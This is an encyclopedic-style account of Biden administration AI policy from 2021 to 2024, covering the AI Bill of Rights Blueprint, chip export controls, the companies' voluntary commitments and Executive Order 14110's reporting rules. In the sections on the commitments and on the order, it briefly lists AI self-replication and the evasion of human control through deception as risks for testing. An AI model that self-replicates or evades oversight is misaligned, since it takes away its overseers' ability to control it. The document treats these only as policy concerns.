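# Biden White House AI Policy and Executive Order 14110

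## The officials, their offices and the first two years, 2021 to 2022

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to the United States government on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It placed more than 100 requirements on federal agencies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office. Between January 2021 and January 2025, Biden's White House also restricted exports of AI chips, obtained safety promises from AI companies and issued a memorandum on AI and national security. The chip controls arguably had more effect than the order. But Congress passed no general AI law in those years, so the order was the closest thing the country had to one. It covered the testing of powerful models, civil rights, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025,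 hours after taking office, and both supporters and critics have since used it as shorthand for Biden's whole AI policy.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It must draw its authority from existing laws, and any later president can cancel it with a signature. A statute has to pass Congress, but it can create new duties and penalties for private companies, and it stays in force until Congress changes it. Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, told Margonelli (2023), in *How does this country do big things?*, that the coming order was about mobilizing everything the government could do "under existing law".

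Some technical terms recur in the policy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has a copy of them, including a thief, can run or alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

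### Who held which post

Four White House offices shared most of the work. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science. The national security adviser leads the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), and the National Economic Council (NEC) coordinates economic policy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues binding instructions to agencies on how they run themselves. None of the four could regulate a private company by itself, so the White House needed a department with powers from Congress, which in AI policy usually meant the Commerce Department.

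| Post | Official | Period |
|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff | Ron Klain | January 2021 – February 2023 |
| White House chief of staff | Jeff Zients | February 2023 – January 2025 |
| Deputy chief of staff | Bruce Reed | January 2021 – January 2025 |
| Director of OSTP | Eric Lander | June 2021 – February 2022 |
| Acting head of OSTP | Alondra Nelson | February – October 2022 |
| Director of OSTP | Arati Prabhakar | October 2022 – January 2025 |
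| Director of the NEC | Brian Deese | January 2021 – February 2023 |
| Director of the NEC | Lael Brainard | February 2023 – January 2025 |
| National security adviser | Jake Sullivan | January 2021 – January 2025 |
| Technology posts on the White House staff, including at the NSC; later special adviser for AI | Ben Buchanan | 2021 – January 2025 |
| Economic policy aide at the NEC | Elizabeth Kelly | until February 2024 |
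| Director of the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's model-testing body | Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 – February 2025 |

Klain and Deese left in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reed, who later led the White House's AI strategy, and Sullivan stayed throughout the administration. Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations and AI, credits Reed, Sullivan and Biden with giving the AI staff political cover "at every turn". He said this in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, recorded in late 2025.

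The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), whose members the Commerce Department appoints, gave outside advice to the president and the National AI Initiative Office, the OSTP unit that coordinates federal AI work under a 2020 statute. In May 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) added a working group on generative AI, led by the physicist Laura Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao. The group collected public suggestions on managing the technology's risks.

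### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Two AI policy efforts were well under way before ChatGPT was released. The one at OSTP began in October 2021, when the office announced that it would identify the rights that data-driven technologies should respect, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). Its staff spent a year on panels, listening sessions and a formal request for information, and heard from hundreds of people, including high school students and chief executives. OSTP published the result on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release. By then Nelson was again deputy director for science and society.

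Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, set out five protections:

1. Safe and effective systems: nobody should be exposed to automated systems that are dangerous or do not work.
2. Algorithmic discrimination protections: algorithms should not discriminate, and designers should build and use them equitably.
3. Data privacy: systems should have safeguards against abusive data practices built in, and people should have a say in how others use data about them.
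4. Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how it affects what happens to them.
5. Human alternatives, consideration and fallback: people should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach someone who can fix a problem quickly.

The cases that Nelson and colleagues chose show the civil-rights view behind these principles. Older Americans lost critical health benefits when an algorithm changed. Video surveillance software wrongly flagged a student for cheating. Police arrested innocent fathers because of facial recognition, and a system that assumed Black patients had a lower risk of kidney disease kept some of them from getting a transplant. In each case, a system already in use harmed an identifiable person through a decision about something that person needed. Nelson and colleagues stress how often that person belongs to a group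 with a long history of such treatment. A crude scoring formula can wrongly cut off someone's benefits just as a large neural network can, so the remedies depend on the setting in which an agency or company uses a system, and hardly at all on the amount of computing behind it.

The Blueprint had no legal force. OSTP's *About This Document* describes it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and says that neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it. The same disclaimer allows police to withhold notice to protect sources and methods, and accepts that some or all of the principles may not suit some government uses. The exception for police is awkward because wrongful arrest is one of the harms the Blueprint cites at the start. But OSTP is an advisory office and could not have bound a police department, a hospital or a bank. Nelson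 and colleagues therefore presented the Blueprint as a checklist for project managers, a source of wording for legislators and a set of questions for parents to ask school administrators. They called the federal measures announced on the same day "only a down payment".

### From scaling laws to chips

The NSC's work on AI started from a different worry: how much computing power a rival state could put behind the technology. The thinking behind it came from a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and other researchers, several of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic. They found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in training compute, which means that each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by about the same percentage. If that held, progress in AI could partly be bought by paying for more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger model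 than its predecessors, followed in May 2020 and performed as the trend suggested.

That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. *United States Announces Export Controls* notes that every high-end chip in the world involved American technology, directly or indirectly, and that China had no substitute of equal quality.

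A small group arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced of this. Buchanan names himself, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. He told ChinaTalk that the theory was easy compared with getting agencies to act on it, which took until the autumn of 2022.

In a public speech on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay only a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said sanctions had forced Russia's military to use chips from dishwashers, which he took as proof that export controls could wear an adversary down as well as deny it technology. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) treats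 the speech as a major change. Until then, the government had blocked a sale when the item had a likely military use, or when the transfer would end America's advantage in a dual-use technology.

### What the October 2022 rule restricted

On 7 October, three weeks after the speech, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the rule. It cut China off from the best chips and from the means of making its own.

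BIS created a new control category for chips and required a license to export any chip in it to China, with a presumption that it would refuse. The category covered chips with both a processing score of 4,800 or more and an interconnect speed (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS extended the requirement to chips made abroad with American technology through a foreign direct product rule. The control would have had little effect without that extension, because the leading factories are in Taiwan and South Korea.

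BIS restricted chipmaking equipment and other supplies for any Chinese factory producing chips past certain technical thresholds. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists these as advanced-transistor logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometers or below, and flash memory of 128 layers or more. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinationals' plants in China were reviewed case by case. BIS also barred "U.S. persons", which includes green card holders as well as citizens, from supporting such production without a license. Ambrose (2022) reported that this rule left staff based in China in immediate danger of breaking the law.

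BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave military reasons for the rule, citing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, battlefield decision-making and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. AGI is not part of the argument, and Buchanan maintains that it didn't need to be, because the case for the controls was sound without it. That seems fair, but the people who pushed hardest for the rule did so because they expected compute to make AI much more powerful, and the published rationale includes only some of that reasoning.

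### Why the parameters changed, and what came after

Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, found a gap in the export controls within weeks. The controls covered only chips that met tests for both arithmetic performance and interconnect speed, so Nvidia could legally keep the performance and slow the interconnect. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with what Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* calls "cut-down communication capabilities". BIS concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the originals.

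In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test and added a measure called performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimeters. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 826 square millimeters, so its total processing performance is 4,992 and its density is about 6.0. The A800, which has a slower interconnect, has the same two numbers. Under the new rule a data center chip needed a full license if its total processing performance was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and the density was at least 5.92. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have had a total processing performance of about 2,500, below the old 4,800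 threshold, but its density would still have been about 6.0, so it would have needed a license under the new rule.

According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, BIS did not just lower the main threshold to 1,600 because that would have covered gaming chips and obsolete products. Instead, the agency set lighter notification requirements for the most powerful gaming chips and for data center chips somewhat below that threshold. It also extended licensing to 43 more countries and, for the first time, tied a control to the location of the buyer's headquarters, so a Chinese company would need a license to get restricted chips through a subsidiary in Germany, for example. CSET noted that Chinese firms could still rent time on the same chips from cloud companies based outside China.

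BIS issued two more rules at the end of Biden's term. The first, in December 2024, added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and on more types of chipmaking equipment. The second, the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system in which BIS allotted many countries a fixed amount of processing performance. It would also have controlled the export of certain model weights for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. They never had to, because that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Most of the rule's text was removed in November 2026, according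 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Unlike Executive Order 14110, the older controls remained in effect after Biden left office. They are agency regulations under a 2018 statute, and they stay in force until BIS amends them.

### Buchanan's verdict and the objections

In late 2025, Buchanan thought the central bet on compute had been right and wished only that the White House had moved faster. He told Schneider that the density test should have been in place in 2022 and that the limits on high-bandwidth memory should have come well before the end of 2024. The more aggressive course on chipmaking equipment would have been to use the foreign direct product rule to impose a near-blanket ban, as BIS had done with chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies make much of the equipment. Buchanan did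 not dispute Schneider's point that, under the gentler approach, exports of this equipment to China had doubled after the controls began, and BIS could list one Chinese factory while the one across the street went on buying.

These regrets come from a self-described maximalist, and they leave open whether the government could enforce the rules it already had. Buchanan conceded that BIS is "chronically underfunded" when he described what he considered the best counterargument. He rejected that argument because he thought the government should and could build the capacity, and he mentioned that the White House had helped hire probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024. But those hires were spread across many agencies and all of AI policy, so they do not show whether anyone was checking data centers in Southeast Asia.

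Later events have favored the skeptics on this point. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The case at the center of the hearing shows how a buyer could get around the headquarters test. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) draws on *New York Times* reporting about Megaspeed, a company that passed to a newly formed Singapore owner three weeks after BIS introduced that test. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because on paper it was Singaporean.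 McGuire's criticism is damaging even though he supports the controls. He was on the NSC team that designed them and wants them to be stricter.

The objections about cost are older. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to public comments from 2022. One commenter warned that small firms would give up lawful trade because they could not follow the rule, and another said it affected tens of millions of separate items. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS denied that only a handful of experts could understand the rule, but it did simplify the rule. It defended the timing more firmly, arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. That is a good reason for acting quickly, but it does not address lost sales, and BIS acknowledged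 that it shared the concern about acting alone.

It is harder to tell how much the controls slowed China than either camp tends to admit. A leaky control still raises prices and causes delay. But McGuire regards the number of diverted chips as the most important fact the hearings could have established, and Huang did not supply it. In Buchanan's view, even a large lead only "buys us time", and a government deserves credit for it only if it uses that time well.

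The United States has since loosened some of the controls and tightened others. In January 2026 BIS began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China after case-by-case review. This followed a December 2025 announcement by Trump that gave the United States 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Since 19 November 2026 a stricter rule has required licenses for most chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. CSET had pointed out the rental gap three years before.

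## From the ChatGPT demonstration to the signing of the order, 2023

In March 2023, five months after the chip controls, Prabhakar took a laptop into the Oval Office and showed Biden ChatGPT. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and had joked at the ceremony about a lawsuit between their home states, New Jersey and Delaware. Prabhakar recalled in WIRED's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024) that her team asked the chatbot to explain the case to a first grader, then write a Supreme Court brief about it, then turn it into a song in Springsteen's style. They also used an image generator to make a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, behind the president's desk. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) places the session in April and adds that Biden watched deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos)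 of himself.

Prabhakar said that Biden already knew about AI and that the main thing that changed in that period was "his sense of urgency". She ran the laptop demonstration, so she is not a neutral judge of its effect. ChatGPT had been public for about four months by then, and the White House would probably have acted without the demonstration.

Biden was cautious in public. On 4 April he told PCAST, his council of science advisers, that AI could help with disease and climate change but carried risks for society, the economy and national security. When a reporter asked whether it was dangerous, he said, "It remains to be seen," and added, "It could be." He also said that social media had already shown what a powerful technology can do without safeguards, a comparison his staff repeated for the next year (Biden 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*). His specific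 request was for Congress to pass a privacy law. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, welcomed the attention but did not expect the remarks to change what he called a "laissez-faire approach" to commercial AI.

In May, Biden and Harris met with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Buchanan, who became special adviser for AI the following month, said the White House used the meeting to raise the need for voluntary commitments, and then worked with the companies on them. The companies asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity. In June, Biden met with researchers and civil society advocates in San Francisco, and in early July Harris met with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders.

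### The eight commitments

On 21 July Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. The country had to be "clear eyed and vigilant" about emerging technologies, he said, in remarks quoted in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The full text is in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). In short, the companies promised:

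1. Red-teaming: to test major new models themselves and with outside experts, looking at biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.
2. Information sharing: to set up or join a forum for sharing safety standards and warnings about dangerous capabilities, and to work closely with governments.
3. Weight security: to keep unreleased model weights in a secure environment, limit access to staff who need them, and run a program to detect insider threats.
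4. Outside reporting: to reward people who find and responsibly report flaws, for example through bounties or contests.
5. Marking AI content: to develop watermarks or other proof of origin for AI-generated audio and visual material, and tools for checking whether a company's own system made a particular item.
6. Public reports: to publish the capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety test results of each significant new model.
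7. Research on societal risks: to give priority to work on bias, discrimination and privacy, and to protect children.
8. Public benefit: to support AI research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and to help students and workers prosper from the technology.

The third commitment is fairly exact, but the seventh, which includes "empowering trust and safety teams", is so loose that it is hard to see how a company could break it. The fifth does not cover text, the main thing ChatGPT produced. The item on the list closest to the fear of AI escaping human control is self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself. None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing.

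The companies meant the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations. It had consulted 20 other governments, including Japan and Kenya, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The eight additional companies were Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Zients and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, hosted them at the White House on 12 September.

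The companies that signed in September agreed to a different definition of the models covered. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Three days later, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every model no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. The September version covered models more powerful than the best one the company itself had produced.

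The change was large for smaller developers. If a company's best model was well below GPT-4 and its next one would close half the gap, the July wording did not commit it to testing or reporting on the new model, but the September wording did. Without the change, several of the new signatories might have promised very little. But under either wording, the model-specific commitments excluded a company's existing models and any new model weaker than its best.

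### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. The researchers scored 16 companies, including Apple, which had signed in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave a company a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, with 13% (four indicators). The scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept a promise but published nothing about it got no points for it, even though only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish.

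This matters most for weight security, where the average score was 17% and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points. The other 11 companies' zeros mean that, well over a year after the first signing, outsiders could not check the promise with the most direct bearing on national security. They do not show that those companies left their weights unguarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company has a good reason not to describe its defenses to potential thieves, and that the commitment suits some signatories badly because they largely do not develop models.

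The overall ranking should also be read with caution. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 indicators and weight security for three, which favors companies that publish long documents about their models. Apple had only about five months between signing and the cutoff. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and they might have tested their models and published the results even without the commitments. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, and they recommend that future agreements require companies to report this.

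Buchanan had a more favorable view. In the Washington AI Network podcast interview *White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024), he said that the companies had made their promises to the public as well as to the president, and that anyone could read the lengthy test reports that now accompanied major releases. The host, Tammy Haddad, objected that "no one even reads their privacy settings". Public scrutiny can help hold companies to the sixth commitment, since a missing report is easy to notice, but it can't do much to hold them to the third.

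Other officials were careful not to oversell the commitments. Prabhakar told the Associated Press in August 2023 that the realities of the market limited how far companies could go, even with good intentions. She spoke shortly before hackers tested AI systems at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas, at an event the White House had helped organize. When asked when an executive order would come, she said only "fast".

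### Drafting and signing the order

Zients attributed the hurry to Biden, recalling that the president had told him, "We can't move at a normal government pace." The Associated Press reported the remark on the day of the signing, in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023). Biden believed the government had dealt with social media too late and that young Americans were living with the consequences.

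Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits Reed with leading the government-wide effort behind both the commitments and the order. This description comes from his next employer, but it fits his role after the signing, when he convened the White House AI Council, a group of top officials from across the government. Buchanan coordinated the administration's AI work from the chief of staff's office and called Elizabeth Kelly, then at the NEC, "a key partner in the executive order". Prabhakar also helped get the order issued.

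Former president Barack Obama helped from outside the administration. Landers and Barr report, citing aides, that he "helped draft" the policy, but the activities they describe are closer to advice and persuasion. He met industry leaders and pressed them on bias as well as national security, talked to academics and advocates, and discussed regulation with congressional leaders, including Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. He and Biden talked about AI over lunch in June. Zients called his advice "critical", though a chief of staff could be expected to praise a former president of his own party.

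Labor and civil rights groups allied with the Democrats also pressed for the order to address harms that were already happening. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met with the White House. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write AI principles as a Biden official, told Boak and O'Brien that one of the hardest questions inside the government was what to do about AI in law enforcement, including at the borders. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had left the same question open a year earlier.

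Prabhakar told WIRED that the order was so "bulky" because the White House had deliberately chosen a broad approach. Fraud, weapons, discrimination and job losses would affect different people at different times, so no single measure could deal with them all. The broad approach also gave each group pressing the White House something it wanted, but it left agencies with a very long list of tasks.

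By the autumn, Biden's science council had devoted two meetings to AI, and his Cabinet had discussed it at two of its own. On Thursday 26 October he met his aides in the Oval Office to go through the final text of the order. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine, the war between Israel and Hamas and the election of a new House speaker. This account comes from a White House eager to show that the president was engaged, but it fits other accounts of his meetings on AI. When his meeting with advocates in San Francisco was about to run over, he told them to take as long as they needed.

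Biden signed the order on 30 October in the East Room, before an audience that Buchanan remembered as 200 "AI people". Biden told them about seeing a deepfake of himself. After signing, he returned to the lectern and said, in Buchanan's paraphrase, that the technology was new to many in government and that he would need everyone in the room. The next day he met the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Buchanan found that meeting impressively bipartisan, but by June 2024 he conceded that Congress had passed little.

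### Harris in London

Harris spoke at the American embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the AI Safety Summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was hosting at Bletchley Park. The summit was supposed to focus on the most advanced models and the worst things they might do. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then turned to harms to individuals. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum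 of AI risk".

Harris used "existential" in two senses. A threat to humanity's existence could kill everyone and prevent future generations from being born, while the loss of a health plan can ruin one person's life. Someone worried mainly about extinction could accept everything Harris said about individual harms and still think extinction needs separate attention, because a government can compensate a wronged patient and change the algorithm, but neither is possible after extinction. Her argument is stronger as a claim about priorities, because the individual harms were already occurring and a summit that defined safety by the capabilities of future models could easily have ignored them. Two of her examples closely match ones in the Blueprint, so she was also bringing OSTP's earlier civil-rights agenda into a discussion that had largely shifted to weapons and frontier models.

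Both of the catastrophes she named involve people misusing AI. She did not discuss a system that acts against its operators' wishes.

Harris used the speech to announce the AI Safety Institute, $200 million from ten philanthropies for AI in the public interest, and the support of 30 countries for American principles on military AI. She also called the companies' commitments a "minimum" baseline and warned that some companies would put profit first without strong oversight. She said little about the British summit. A source in Britain's technology department told Reuters, in a report published by RNZ (2023), that an American "policy blitz" at the same time was not necessarily bad, but that the hosts would prefer guests not to leave early. The summit produced a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, and Buchanan said governments built on its principles in Seoul in May 2024.

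### How the officials described the risks

All of them said that AI brought both promise and danger, and they differed mainly in which danger they mentioned first. For Biden it was deception, and the fakes he had seen led him to make labeling AI-generated content a priority. He also worried about older people getting calls from scammers who sounded like their relatives. In October 2023 Reed described the president as "impressed and alarmed". Reed called voice cloning "incredible and terrifying", because three seconds of someone's speech were enough to fake a whole conversation. He and Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed said the president "saw plenty more to worry about". The film is the only part of Reed's account that concerns an AI acting on its own.

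In June 2024 Buchanan called the speed of change both the most exciting and the scariest thing about AI. When Haddad named Elon Musk in a question about people who think AI will end the world, Buchanan replied that Musk had been to the White House for a good conversation and also ran an AI company. But he took the risk of biological weapons seriously, and used it as his first example of what the government's testing guidance would cover.

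Prabhakar talked more than the others about harms already under way. In her August 2023 interview with O'Brien, *Adviser Calls For AI Safeguards*, she started with a chatbot that users could coax into explaining how to build a weapon, but went on to the "distressing history" of facial recognition and wrongful arrests of Black people, and to what companies can learn by combining scattered personal data. By June 2024 she thought fake nude images, especially of women and girls, were the first harm from generative AI to reach a massive scale. She told Hendrix (2024), in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, that some employers were also using AI to watch their workers in ways that "dehumanize jobs". Much of this is close to Harris's position, though Prabhakar made the case without redefining any terms. Neither Harris in London nor Prabhakar in these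 two interviews mentioned AGI.

Prabhakar was also the most open about how little anyone could measure. She compared AI in 2023 with medicine before clinical trials, when a powder "might make you better or it might kill you". Trials never made drugs fully predictable, she said, but they taught doctors enough to use them. Ten months later she told Hendrix that the field was "still in the early days" of working out how to assess whether a model is safe and effective, and that the standard depended on the use, with medical advice held to a very different one from poetry. This is a difficulty for a policy built around testing models before release, because a developer can check whether a model helps with bioweapons but cannot test in advance how every hospital, employer or police force will use it. Biden's order relied on both testing models and scrutinizing their uses. It gave the Commerce Department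 the job of improving the tests, for which Prabhakar thought the department needed far more money.

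## What Executive Order 14110 required and what agencies did, October 2023 to 2024

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens with eight principles. AI had to be safe and secure, and the government had to promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers and safeguard privacy. It also had to manage the risks of its own AI and lead other countries in setting safeguards. Most of the rest of the order assigns particular officials tasks, many of them due within a year.

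The White House could reach people and companies outside the executive branch only indirectly. Agencies that fund life-science research were to require recipients, as a condition of funding, to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. For AI developers, the White House used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and demand information from companies. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Biden could only encourage to act.

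Section 12 created the White House AI Council to coordinate the work. Reed chaired it as deputy chief of staff for policy, and its 28 other listed members included the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 contains the order's main requirements for AI companies. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". To meet the order's definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

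The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many targets, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. Harris did not mention the third in her London speech two days after the order. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards for users.

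Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were keeping them secure
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done about any problems.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The reporting requirement on model weights covered the voluntary commitment that outsiders found hardest to check, because companies would not want to publish details that could help thieves. They could give those details to Commerce in confidence.

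Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, and it gave Commerce no power to stop them, even if they reported that a model could help someone make a bioweapon. The section also did not require any particular test, and companies had to share results only from tests they had chosen to run. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to share results on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

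### How the thresholds worked

Before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so the order used training compute as a stand-in for capability. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

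A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). For each parameter, processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26, which is just over the order's reporting threshold of 10^26. With 16 trillion tokens, training would take 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have to report the model.

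The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with all the machines in one data center and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching it would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, based on their 16-bit speed. Such a cluster running at its maximum would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of the maximum the same job would take 29 days. At full speed, the cluster would reach the biological threshold in less than 17 minutes.

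The general threshold of 10^26 was deliberately high. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) compares it with the threshold of 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act. In September 2024 BIS, which ran the reporting program, said that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The research group Epoch AI later estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was well above the threshold, but Trump had revoked the order the month before. While the order was in force, the threshold therefore mattered mainly for models that companies were planning or still training.

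Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose a rule making American cloud companies report foreign customers who train very large models. Commerce did so in January 2024. The chip export controls had left foreign customers able to rent chips through the cloud that they could not buy. The proposed rule would identify such customers to the government but would not stop them from renting the chips.

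### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

The order does not specify which part of the Defense Production Act it relies on. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise".

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that section 705 of the Defense Production Act does not authorize the order's demands for information. The president may demand information only to enforce or administer the Act, which is meant to ensure that the country has the goods it needs for defense. Truman used the Act to expand industry during the Korean War, and Trump used it to get ventilators during the pandemic. AI is not in short supply, and Mehra sees no clear connection between defense and the order's concerns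 about bias or fraud. A court might therefore apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance.

One weakness in this argument is that Mehra draws the order's purposes from passages on fraud, bias and the labeling of AI content, which come from the opening sections that introduce the whole order. Section 4.2 requires the reports for a narrower reason, to ensure the continuous availability of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Section 705 also allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Mehra quotes that language but reads it as limited by the Act's concern with physical supplies.

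BIS relied on the power to study industry. It argued that manufacturers were already using AI in military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS said the government also needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models. Mehra accepts that an order aimed at specific foreign threats could be lawful, so part of the dispute is about how the White House justified its demand.

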